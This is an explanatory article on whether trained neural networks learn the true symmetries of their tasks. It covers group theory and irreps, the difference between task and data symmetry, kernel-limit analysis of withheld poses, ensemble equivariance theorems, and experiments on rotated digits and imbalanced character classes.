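# Do Trained Neural Networks Learn the Real Symmetries of Their Domain?

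## What it means for a network to learn a symmetry

A symmetry of a problem is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged or alters it in a predictable way. For example, a chair lying on its side is still a chair. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, but the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Neural network designers have long wanted to exploit symmetries, because a network that gives the same answer for every pose of a chair doesn't need separate examples of each pose.

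A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training by gradient descent changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. Nothing in this procedure refers to symmetry, so for years engineers who wanted a symmetry in a scientific model designed it in. Many now leave it out. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, dropped the exact symmetry built into AlphaFold 2's architecture and learns from transformed training examples instead (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, 2026). In simulations of atoms, models with no physical symmetry designed in now compete successfully with those that have it, according to *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical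 symmetries* (2026). These models clearly work, but it is less clear whether they have learned the real symmetry of their domain or only a regularity in their examples. In *LieGG* (2022), Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues had already asked how accurately learned symmetries reflect the true ones.

### Groups, orbits and frequencies

A square looks the same after a turn of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Two quarter turns make a half turn, and a quarter turn followed by a three-quarter turn returns the square to where it began. These four turns form a group, which is a set of transformations with four properties: combining any two members gives another member, the bracketing of a long combination makes no difference, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The order in which members are combined can matter. It doesn't for turns in the plane, but a book turned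 a quarter about its spine and then a quarter about its bottom edge ends up in a different position from one turned in the opposite order. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses the same square and shows that its turns have the same structure as addition on a clock with four hours, where 1 plus 3 comes to zero just as 90 plus 270 degrees does.

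If g is a member of the group and x is an input, gx is the transformed input. The orbit of x is the set of all gx. For the Mona Lisa and the four quarter turns, the orbit is the painting in four orientations. A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every g and every x, so it has a single value on each orbit. A face recognizer should be invariant, giving the same name for all four pictures. A function is equivariant if f(gx) = r(g)f(x), where r(g) is the transformation of the output that matches g. A program that outlines the face should be equivariant, since the outline has to turn with the picture. Invariance is the special case in which r(g) leaves the output unchanged.

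In most cases of interest r(g) is a matrix, and combining two members of the group corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Such an assignment of matrices is a representation. Some representations split into smaller ones that never mix, and those that cannot be split are irreducible representations, or irreps.

Waves on a circle make this concrete. Let h(x) be the brightness at angle x around the rim of a plate. Fourier analysis writes h as a constant plus waves cos(lx) and sin(lx), where the frequency l = 1, 2, 3, ... counts how often the wave repeats on its way around. Now turn the plate by an angle φ. The wave cos(lx) becomes

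cos(l(x − φ)) = cos(lφ) cos(lx) + sin(lφ) sin(lx),

which is a mixture of the cosine and the sine of the same frequency. No other frequency enters. Each frequency is thus a closed block of two dimensions, and *A Wigner-Eckart Theorem for Group Equivariant Convolution Kernels* (2020) gives it as a standard result that the block is irreducible. Turning the plate by φ rotates the two coefficients of block l by lφ, so the block of frequency 3 goes round three times as fast as the plate. If the group has only N evenly spaced turns, the list of irreps stops at frequency N/2, as *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) sets out, because on N points a faster wave is indistinguishable from a slower one. Irreps give researchers something definite to look for inside a trained network, namely weights that rise and fall around the group at a single frequency.

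### Augmented data and built-in symmetry

Data augmentation changes the training examples and leaves the network's design unconstrained. At each training step, the engineer applies a random member of the group to the input and the matching transformation to its label. A chair might appear tilted at one step and upside down at the next, always with the label "chair". The method takes little effort and suits any architecture, but the engineer has to know the symmetry beforehand, and the network sees only finitely many copies. Sixteen rotations of a shape, for example, are sixteen points on an infinite orbit. Santos-Escriche and colleagues stress that the symmetry a network learns this way is approximate. The deviation is usually measured by the equivariance error, the typical distance between f(gx) and r(g)f(x). *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* cites work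 on atoms in which this error was negligible compared with the models' ordinary errors.

An equivariant architecture restricts the function instead, so that the symmetry holds exactly for any weights, including the random ones before training. A convolutional layer, for example, slides one small filter across an image, so shifting the image shifts the layer's output by the same amount, except near the edges. Averaging over a finite group can also build in a symmetry. For any f, the average of f(gx) over all g in the group is invariant, because transforming x only reorders the terms of the sum. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein describe the common design as a stack of equivariant layers followed by an invariant step; using invariant layers throughout would make the set of functions available to training strictly smaller.

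The guarantee limits a network's accuracy where the assumed symmetry is wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a lower bound on the error. An invariant network gives the same answer for every member of an orbit, so when the members have different labels, it does best by giving the most frequent one. In one of their examples, two inputs in the same orbit have different labels and make up 40 and 30 percent of the data. An invariant network then gets at least 30 percent of the data wrong, however long it trains.

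### Task, distribution, sample and network

Talk of "the symmetry" of a problem runs together four things. Write y(x) for the correct answer to x, p(x) for how often x occurs in the source of the data, S for the training set that someone collected from that source, and f for the function that the trained network ends up computing. For all g and x:

- the task is symmetric if y(gx) = y(x);
- the input distribution is symmetric if p(gx) = p(x);
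- the sample is symmetric if S contains gx whenever it contains x;
- the network is symmetric if f(gx) = f(x).

The equivariant version has r(g) in front of the right-hand side in the conditions on the task and the network. None of the four conditions implies another. The first condition is task symmetry and the second is data symmetry, and most confusion about learned symmetry comes from mistaking one for the other.

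The group of all rotations is not a task symmetry of reading handwritten digits, because a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. Wang and colleagues note that under the half turn a 0 keeps its label, a 6 changes it, and a 4 becomes a shape that does not occur in the data. Small tilts leave every digit's label unchanged, but they do not form a group, because eighteen tilts of ten degrees add up to a half turn. Data symmetry can still hold when task symmetry fails. If cards with digits are dropped at random on a table and photographed from above, every orientation is equally common, even though a half turn still exchanges 6 and 9.

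Researchers disagree about how to classify this example. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, treat 6 and 9 as distinct characters that look alike. On that view, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is still a 6, but one that never occurs, so the asymmetry belongs to the distribution. They base this partly on the fact that classifiers tell the two digits apart with high accuracy. The view of Wang and colleagues fits the task as people use it, since anyone shown a rotated 6 reads a 9. This disagreement shows that a task symmetry is a claim about the right answer on inputs that may be absent from the data, and someone has to specify that answer.

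Chairs are the opposite case, where the task has a symmetry that the data lack. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) points out that a chair remains a chair upside down, so rotation is a symmetry of the task. Photographs of chairs don't show this symmetry, because chairs stand on their legs. Lawrence and colleagues measured how uneven the orientations are in ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories. They trained a classifier to tell the original shapes from randomly rotated copies, and it was right 93.9 percent of the time. If all orientations were equally common, it could only have guessed and would have been right half the time.

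A sample can be less symmetric than the distribution it comes from. Even if chairs floated in every orientation, a dataset with one picture of each chair would contain only one point from each chair's orbit. Real samples are also uneven. Perin and Deny give the example of a child who handles a few toys in every pose but sees heavy furniture in only some poses. The toys are evidence that an object's identity does not depend on its pose, but it is an open question whether a learner applies that evidence to the furniture.

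Theory gives some support to the idea that a network learns the symmetries of its data distribution. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) finds, for the learning problems and global minima it treats, that if transforming inputs and labels together leaves the data distribution unchanged, then the network's function is equivariant under that transformation. This result applies when objects appear equally often in every orientation, but not when chairs are usually upright. Lawrence and colleagues tested the latter case on ModelNet40. A network trained on the original dataset classified 78.1 percent of test shapes correctly in their usual orientation, but only 16.9 percent after random rotation. Training on rotated copies raised accuracy on rotated shapes to about 62 percent, but lowered accuracy on unrotated shapes to about the same level, probably because orientation had been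 a useful clue to category and augmentation removed it.

### Three grades of success

Claims that a network "has learned" a symmetry vary in strength. The weakest is in-range success, which means the network behaves correctly on new inputs under transformations like those in training. A stronger claim is transfer, which means it behaves correctly on transformations outside the training range, or on an object in a pose that only other objects had in the training set. The strongest claim is that the network's internal computation uses the symmetry, so that the same mechanism handles every transformed version of an input.

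Success within the training range does not establish transfer beyond it, because a network can succeed there by learning a separate rule for each pose or by interpolating between neighboring examples. The fall from 78.1 to 16.9 percent illustrates this gap when the training range is a single orientation. Perin and Deny found a gap even when training covered most of the orbit. In their rotated-digit experiments, accuracy on new examples of familiar cases was close to training accuracy, but accuracy on a withheld pose of one digit was far lower. Longer training may close such a gap, since some networks show grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing the training examples to answering unseen ones correctly, but more than 1,000 passes through the data produced no such jump in these experiments.

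The step from transfer to mechanism fails for a different reason: many computations have the same outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its color, so a single picture shows a network's behavior on every possible input. One network, which draws a nearly symmetric skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The pictures are effectively identical, but the left-right symmetry appears in the bred network's early layers and persists, while the trained network's two halves don't match until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network may open the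 skull's mouth wider, whereas in the trained network it smears the image and breaks the symmetry. This is one small kind of network, and the training data covered the whole picture, so there were no unseen inputs where a learned symmetry could have helped. The example still shows that a network can produce the right output for every input without using a shared computation for the two halves.

For some architectures, we can infer a network's mechanism from its behavior, at least when the invariance is exact. *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) proves that for certain families of functions, if the function is invariant to a group, its weights must nearly match the group's irreducible representations. A deep network like the skull network can achieve the same invariance in more ways.

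Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked for all three grades in one system, a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that classifies objects given as clouds of points. In-range success varied with the group of transformations. With augmentation, the transformer learned shifts, rotations and changes of size from modest numbers of copies, had more trouble with combinations of these, and did worst with transformations that distort angles. To test transfer, they trained networks on small shifts, rotations or rescalings and tested them on larger ones excluded from training. The transformer's invariance largely carried over, but a simpler architecture, DeepSets, did little better than chance on shifts.

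They then examined the network's internals. A transformer computes attention scores that determine how much each point draws on each other point. In the simplest case, these scores are proportional to the inner products of the points' coordinates, which do not change when the whole cloud rotates. In the trained network, the attention pattern stayed nearly constant under rotation. For shifts, attention tended to settle on one landmark point, and the attention output pointed against the signal it was added to. This would be expected if the network subtracts the landmark's position from all the others, which cancels any shift. Both findings suggest a mechanism but do not prove it, because the researchers leave to later work the intervention that would show whether the network's behavior depends on it.

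### Why equal training loss cannot settle it

Suppose a task has a symmetry, and the training set contains some orbits in full but is missing many members of others. Many functions fit every training example, but only some of them also respect the symmetry on the missing inputs. Which kind does gradient descent find, and what determines this?

The training loss cannot show whether a network's function is symmetric outside S, because it sums errors only over the inputs in S. Suppose one function labels furniture correctly at every angle, and another agrees with it on all upright furniture but labels any upside-down chair "lamp". Both have zero loss on a training set of upright furniture. The loss also does not favor symmetric functions, since they are a subset of the available functions and the best fit among them can at most equal the best fit overall. In *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances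 Automatically using Gradients*, van der Ouderaa, Immer and van der Wilk (2023) observe that a loss which measures fit to the data does not encourage symmetries, because symmetries are constraints. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) likewise objects that maximum likelihood, the principle behind most training losses, selects for flexibility.

A low loss on fresh examples from the same source is no better evidence, since fresh photographs of chairs are upright too. The skull example shows that even a perfect score on every possible input would not show which mechanism the network uses. When two functions have the same loss, the architecture, the starting weights, and the path that gradient descent takes from there determine which one the network learns.

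## Theory of when a symmetry carries over to unseen cases

Gradient descent is hard to analyze mathematically because every step changes many weights at once and each change affects the next. The analysis becomes tractable in the limit where the number of neurons per layer (the width) grows toward infinity. With suitably scaled starting weights, the average prediction of the trained networks then approaches an explicit formula. Several groups have used this limit to work out when a symmetry carries over to cases missing from the training set. Perin and Deny conclude that ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. Other researchers prove that the same kind of network, averaged over many training runs, becomes exactly symmetric, even on inputs unlike anything in the training set. These conclusions can both be true because they rest on different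 assumptions about which transformed copies the training set contains.

### Prediction by similarity

Suppose gradient descent takes one small step on a training example x′ with label y′, using squared error as the loss. Each weight w moves in proportion to its influence on the output at x′. The step also changes the output at every other input x, by approximately

η (y′ − f(x′)) k(x, x′), where k(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w).

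Here η is the step size, the sum runs over all the weights, and k is the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is large when the same weights push the outputs at x and x′ in the same direction, so it measures how similar the two inputs are. Training on one chair pulls the network's answer toward "chair" on every input similar to that chair in this sense.

In an ordinary network k changes during training, because the derivatives depend on the weights. In the infinite-width limit each weight moves so little that k keeps its initial value, which depends only on the architecture and on how the engineer draws the starting weights. After long training on n examples, the prediction averaged over random starts is then

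f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + ... + cₙk(x, xₙ),

where the coefficients c are the ones that make f match the label at every training point. This procedure is called kernel regression. The prediction for a new input depends only on its similarities to the training points, on the similarities among those points, and on their labels. If a symmetry is to carry over to an unseen pose, it has to do so through these similarities.

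### The error on one missing pose

Perin and Deny study training sets in which some classes appear in every rotation and others in only some, like the child's toys and furniture. The simplest version has two objects, A with label +1 and B with label −1, each in N evenly spaced rotations. One of these 2N points, a view of A, is missing from the training set. The points can be listed around a circle so that views of A and B alternate. If the similarity between two points depends only on how many places apart they are, the table K of all pairwise similarities is circulant, which means that each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

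Because K is circulant, multiplying it by a wave of frequency l around the circle returns the same wave multiplied by a number λₗ, its eigenvalue. When near neighbors are similar and distant points are not, slow waves have larger eigenvalues than fast ones. The correct labels here alternate between +1 and −1, which is the fastest wave possible on 2N points, with frequency N.

The prediction for the missing view follows from a short calculation. Call the prediction 1 − ε, so that ε is the error. The values at all 2N points are then the correct labels minus a spike of height ε at the missing point. Kernel regression chooses the missing value that minimizes a cost: split the values into waves, divide each wave's squared amplitude by its eigenvalue, and add up the results. Fast waves are therefore expensive when their eigenvalues are small. The correct labels consist of the wave of frequency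 N alone, while a spike contains every wave in equal amounts. Working out the sum gives

cost = 2N/λ_N − 2ε/λ_N + ε² m,

where m is the mean of 1/λ over all 2N waves. The cost is lowest when its derivative with respect to ε is zero, at

ε = (1/λ_N) / m.

The error ε is thus the inverse of the highest-frequency eigenvalue, divided by the mean of the inverse eigenvalues. If ε is below 1, the prediction 1 − ε is positive and the network labels the missing view correctly. If ε is above 1, the network puts the view in the wrong class.

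The error is small when λ_N is large, which happens when A and B are easy to tell apart. It is also small when the mean m is large, which happens when the views of each object are packed so densely that many of the intermediate waves have eigenvalues near zero. Perin and Deny illustrate both effects with two rings of points in space and a standard similarity measure that falls off with distance. The error on the missing point shrinks as they move the rings apart or add points to each ring.

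### A four-point example

With two views per object, the four points are, in order, A upright (missing), B upright, A upside down and B upside down. The first row of K is (1, a, b, a), where a is the similarity between any view of A and any view of B, and b is the similarity between the two views of the same object. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, the last of which corresponds to the alternating labels.

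| a (A to B) | b (two views of one object) | Eigenvalues | Error ε | Prediction for A upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.73 | −0.73 (wrong) |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.9, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 (right) |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3.2, 0, 0, 0.8 | 0 | 1 (right) |

In the first row, the inverse eigenvalues are about 0.37, 2, 2 and 3.33, with a mean of 1.93, and 3.33 divided by 1.93 is 1.73. The second row has the same group, orbits, labels and similarity between the two views of A. Only the similarity between A and B is different, and this changes the answer. For b = 0.5, the prediction changes sign when a is about 0.41. The outcome depends on nearness to the other class, with no separate influence from the symmetry.

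Object B appears in both poses. In kernel regression, its two views count only as two examples of the label −1, though a person might take them as evidence that turning an object over doesn't change what it is. A network trained on the upside-down A alone would predict 0.5 for the upright A. Adding both views of B to the training set lowers that prediction to 0.33 when B looks unlike A, and to −0.73 when B looks like A.

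The last row of the table describes an architecture with the symmetry built in. If the network can't distinguish the two views of an object, then b = 1, two eigenvalues are zero, their inverses are infinite and the error vanishes. Perin and Deny prove that this happens for shifts in convolutional networks that end by averaging over all image positions. The guarantee doesn't cover rotations, and a convolutional network that ends in an ordinary fully connected layer lacks it even for shifts.

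### Rotated digits

Real images don't satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly, so Perin and Deny also ran experiments. They rotated each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset to eight angles and trained networks on everything except the upright pose of one digit. They repeated this for each of the ten digits, using three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer; a small convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention. All three did far worse on the withheld pose than on familiar ones, and longer training didn't help.

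Accuracy on the withheld pose rose gradually with the number of angles, until all three architectures succeeded. This is what we would expect if the networks rely on training views close to the withheld pose. With eight angles, the closest training view of an upright 5 is a 5 tilted by 45 degrees, while with 36 angles it would be tilted by only 10. A network that had learned the general rule from the nine complete digits would not need such close views.

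The researchers then compared the formula with these results. Two digits in eight rotations do not alternate around a circle, so the researchers forced K into circulant form by averaging along its diagonals. Nothing justifies this step in advance, but with it the formula closely tracked the exact kernel prediction across many pairs of digits, both for MLPs with one and five hidden layers and for a convolutional network with a fully connected last layer. It also agreed qualitatively with an MLP of ordinary width trained in the usual way. For the MLP, the formula's eigenvalue λ_N rose with the distance in pixel space between the centers of the two orbits, and its other quantity, m, rose as the orbits became more compact. A nearly round 0, for example, hardly changes as it turns, so its views lie close together.

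A fuller test used all ten digits, with 13 examples of each. The researchers had to average the formula over pairs of examples, and it reproduced the gradual rise in accuracy of a normally trained MLP. It matched the convolutional network that averages over positions less closely. That network made remarkably small errors on withheld rotations, although nothing in its design guarantees this. Perin and Deny speculate that it picks up similarities in the local structure of the rotated images. If so, an architecture can bring the members of an orbit closer together without having their exact symmetry built in.

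The theory also extends from rotations in a plane to every finite group, including those in which the order of operations matters. Irreps replace the waves. The numerator of the error now measures how the labels overlap with the inverse of the kernel, irrep by irrep, and the denominator sums the inverse kernel over all irreps. The result matched direct calculation when Perin and Deny tested it on a group of 16 transformations of a tiny image, built from quarter turns, flips and the reversal of every pixel's sign. The kernel must still give the same similarity when both inputs undergo the same transformation, and the theorem covers only one missing point. For rotations in a plane, Perin and Deny also show that several missing points lead to a set of linear equations instead of a simple ratio. The theory does not cover continuous groups, such as all rotations of a solid object.

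### What complete orbits guarantee

The positive results concern ensembles trained with full augmentation. An ensemble is a collection of networks trained from different random starts, whose outputs are averaged. Full augmentation means that the training set contains every transformed copy of every example, with the matching label. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that with full augmentation under a finite group, an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant for every possible input and at every moment of training.

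For an MLP and an invariant task, the proof needs only the similarity formula. First, transforming both inputs by g leaves their similarity unchanged, so k(gx, gx′) = k(x, x′). Second, transforming the whole augmented training set by g only reorders it, because the set already contains every transformed copy of each example. Comparing gx with the training set therefore gives the same similarities as comparing x with it, in a different order. Third, each similarity is still paired with the same label, because all members of an orbit share one. The weighted sum is therefore the same, so f(gx) = f(x). This holds for any x, including inputs that don't resemble any training example.

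Real ensembles are finite and their networks have finite width, so the symmetry is only approximate. In one test, Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid turns by 90 degrees. On random inputs far from the training data, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied across the four orientations by about 0.8 percent of a typical energy, compared with 82 percent for individual networks. In another test, they trained networks on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 gave the same answer on an average of 15.2 of the 16 orientations, compared with 12.8 for individual networks trained on the same data.

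Giving the same answer for an input and its transformed copies doesn't make that answer correct. For example, a clothing classifier has no correct label for a handwritten 7. Before training, the infinite ensemble's average output is zero for every input, so it is perfectly invariant but useless for prediction.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, prove the result without assuming infinite width, and their proof also covers infinite groups such as all rotations about a point. In the architectures they treat, transforming the input has the same effect on the output as a matching transformation of the weights (up to the transformation of the output, if the task is equivariant). With full augmentation, any weights A and their transformed version gA therefore have the same loss, and gradient descent from gA follows the transformed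 version of its path from A. If the random initialization is as likely to produce gA as A, the two remain equally likely at every later step of training. Each network may be biased toward some orientations, but these biases cancel when the ensemble's outputs are averaged.

The proof also covers training on randomly transformed batches, the usual practice. It requires that the architecture allow the weights gA whenever it allows A. Nordenfors and Flinth tested this condition with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on digits in four orientations and then evaluated on grayscale photographs of animals and vehicles. Ensembles with symmetric filters gave the same answer on an average of 3.89 of the 4 orientations. Ensembles with asymmetric filters violate the condition but still averaged 3.66, which the theory doesn't fully explain.

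Training a thousand networks to get a symmetry takes a lot of compute. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. Under mild assumptions, if that distribution is symmetric at the start, it stays symmetric throughout training on augmented data. Augmentation alone does not guarantee symmetry for a single ordinary network. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) obtains an equivariant trained model by combining augmentation with a regularization term added to the training objective.

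Approximate symmetry also takes much less computation than exact symmetry, at least when an engineer imposes it on a finished model by averaging the model's outputs over transformed inputs. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) count how many transformations from the group G the average must include. For a sufficiently rich class of functions, exact invariance requires all |G| of them. Reducing the squared deviation from invariance to a fraction δ of its original size takes a number proportional to log|G|/δ. For a group of a million transformations and δ = 0.1, their bound is a few hundred. For a group of 100, the bound is more than 100, so it guarantees no improvement over averaging the whole group, although in their illustration five random rotations out of 100 already give a nearly symmetric function.

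This theorem applies to processing a model after training, and Tahmasebi and Weber leave data augmentation to later work. But if a few well-spread transformations can make a function nearly symmetric, a small equivariance error doesn't show that a network contains anything like the exact rule.

### Complete and incomplete orbits

The four-point example shows how the negative and positive results are consistent. If the training set contains only object B, in both poses, turning everything upside down maps the set to itself. Gerken and Kessel's theorem then applies, so the prediction for A must be the same in both poses. That prediction is −2a/(1 + b), or −0.8 for a = 0.6 and −0.27 for a = 0.2 (with b = 0.5). The function is invariant but wrong about A in both poses, as expected of a network that has never seen the label +1.

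When the upside-down A is added to the training set with its correct label, the network fits it, so the output for that view becomes +1. The output for the upright A becomes −0.73 or 0.33. The new example breaks the invariance because turning the upside-down A over gives a view that isn't in the training set, so the set no longer maps to itself. The second step of Gerken and Kessel's proof therefore fails, and Perin and Deny's formula gives the size of the resulting error.

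Full augmentation would fix this by adding the upright A with the label +1, but that is the answer the network was supposed to work out. If someone who knows the group has completed every orbit, the ensemble theorems guarantee that the symmetry extends to entirely new objects. Perin and Deny study the case where some orbits are incomplete and the network has to infer from the complete orbits how to fill them in. In the kernel limit, it can do this only when the missing view happens to lie close enough to views with the right label.

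The number of augmented copies of each image matters less than which orientations are missing from the training data. Random augmentation may include only a few orientations of any one image, but any orientation can be drawn, and Nordenfors and Flinth's theorem holds. In the rotated-digit experiment, the network was trained on seven of the eight orientations of the withheld digit, but the eighth was missing for every example of that digit.

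### What the kernel description leaves out

The kernel approach's largest omission is that real networks change their features, the patterns their hidden neurons respond to. In the kernel limit, hidden neurons keep essentially their initial random responses, as *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) explains, and training only changes how the network combines them. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) describes the approach as powerful but says it suppresses feature learning by design. Perin and Deny cite evidence that in networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes rapidly during the first few passes through the data, in a direction that suits the task.

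The size of the starting weights partly determines how much the features change. In experiments on synthetic data with two linked networks, *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports the lowest test losses when both networks started with small weights and learned features. Larger starting weights moved them toward the kernel regime, and the losses leveled off at higher values. So predictions from the kernel limit can be too pessimistic for networks that learn features.

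A network that changes its features during training could in principle predict the missing view correctly in the four-point example. Suppose that learning to give both views of B the same label leads the network to features that respond similarly to an object and its upside-down version. If the network uses the same features for A, then b rises for A too. With a = 0.6, the prediction for the missing view becomes correct once b exceeds about 0.67. Training on the toys could then improve predictions for the furniture, which is impossible with a fixed kernel. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that networks that learn features also learn symmetries and extend them, at least in some cases. Their evidence that this did not happen comes from rotated digits and fairly small networks with standard starting weights.

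Hajjar and Chizat (2023), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, study a different infinite-width limit, in which the weights move substantially and the network learns features. They prove that if a rotation or reflection leaves both the correct answers and the input distribution unchanged, the network's function is invariant under it throughout training. No ensemble is necessary, because the output is an average over infinitely many neurons whose starting weights favor no direction. But the theorem assumes unlimited data from a symmetric distribution, so it too concerns complete orbits.

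The theory also has narrower gaps. It describes only the average prediction across training runs. It assumes squared error, whereas most classifiers use a different loss. It also covers only transformations that act directly on the pixels, such as rotating a picture. Rotating a solid chair is different because it brings parts into view that the earlier picture didn't show. Perin and Deny expect such symmetries to be no easier for networks to learn.

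The evidence for networks that learn features and see only part of an orbit is experimental, and some of it is more favorable. The point-cloud transformer of Santos-Escriche and colleagues stayed largely invariant under transformations larger than those it was trained on. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) finds that networks trained on small algebra tasks start to answer unseen cases correctly as they acquire the task's symmetry.

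## Experiments that withhold some transformations

An experimenter can test whether a network has learned a symmetry by leaving something out of training and testing on it. One design withholds a range of transformations from every object, for instance by training on rotations of up to 90 degrees and testing on larger ones. Another withholds them from only some objects, so the network has to apply what it learned from the others. A third trains on every transformation and changes the images at test time. Results from one design often don't hold for another.

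Training on a random selection of transformations withholds less than it seems to. For classical statistical estimators, *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that a small random subset of the group gives, in expectation, the full statistical benefit of the symmetry. Random angles leave small gaps that a learner can fill by interpolating from examples on both sides, whereas the interior of a withheld range has no nearby examples.

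In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained small models to predict the next state of a scene, using only a wedge of orientations. For unconstrained networks trained without augmentation, the error at the worst unseen orientation was typically 12.7 times the error inside the wedge in a two-dimensional task, and 17.2 times in a three-dimensional one. Augmentation over the whole symmetry group reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

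### Every transformation in training, new images at test

Training a network on every transformation in a group does not by itself show what the network has learned. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues examined this in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), using handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They left out the 9 because it looks like a 6 when turned upside down. In a separate experiment, they used three horizontal shifts that wrap around the edge of the image. Their network was a five-layer perceptron with 230,000 weights.

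The experiment compared three versions of a neural network. The first learned the invariance from data augmentation alone. The second had the invariance built into its first layer, which applied the same weights to every transformed version of the image and pooled the results. The third was trained with augmentation and a penalty on any change in its output when the input was transformed.

Three measures of invariance use the network's logits f(x), the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities:

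- The distribution error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities for x and for gx. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.
- The logit error is ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖², half the squared distance between the two lists of scores. This is stricter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- The saliency similarity compares the pixels that most influence the answer. The researchers computed a map of these pixels for x and for gx, turned the second map back, and took the cosine of the angle between the two. Identical maps score 1 and maps without overlap score 0.

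| Transformations | Training | Accuracy (%) | Logit error | Distribution error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarter turns | Built-in invariance | 94.6 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Four quarter turns | Augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Four quarter turns | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Three shifts | Built-in invariance | 96.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
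| Three shifts | Augmentation | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Three shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

Networks trained with augmentation alone came within a percentage point of the accuracy of networks with built-in invariance. But the pixels that determined the answer for an upright digit were mostly not the ones that determined it for the same digit on its side. In the last hidden layer, the representations of one digit in its four orientations could lie far apart, though still within the region of the correct class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the network learns a separate set of features for each orientation.

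The saliency score may overstate the difference, since the maps keep only pixels with at least 90 percent of the maximum influence, and a modest change in ranking can alter them substantially. The logit error has no natural scale either. A test with changed inputs is more persuasive. The researchers blended the test digits with pictures of clothing and gradually increased the clothing's share, β. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even with slight blending, while the other two networks kept a low invariance error. This agrees with Gerken and Kessel's results for individual networks on unfamiliar images.

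The penalty repairs the invariance, but with quarter turns it lowers accuracy by six points, partly because it makes the network less sensitive to every change in the input, including changes that matter. For a single linear layer with weight matrix W, reducing the logit error shrinks W along the direction x − gx, and the largest factor by which W can stretch an input never increases. In the trained perceptrons, the corresponding sensitivity was considerably lower with the penalty than without it. A network can therefore score well on invariance partly by responding less to all changes in its input.

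### From some objects to others

In those experiments every digit appeared in every orientation. Real image collections usually have a few common classes and many rare ones. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) asked whether the rare classes benefit from what a network learns on the common ones. They took Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed images until the largest class had 4,828 training examples and the smallest had 5. They then transformed each image once, by randomly rotating it, changing its background brightness, or thickening or thinning its strokes. Because these changes don't depend on the character, a network could in principle learn from thousands of rotated examples of one character that rotation is irrelevant to all of them.

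For each class, Zhou and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the networks' predictions for original and transformed test images. For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. The researchers repeated the experiment on 30 versions of the dataset, each with a different ordering of the classes by size.

A rare class has both fewer characters and fewer angles. To separate these effects, the researchers gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of transformed copies. The trend persisted, so the variety of transformations within a class matters most. This also explains why drawing rare classes more often during training helped only somewhat, since it repeats the same few angles.

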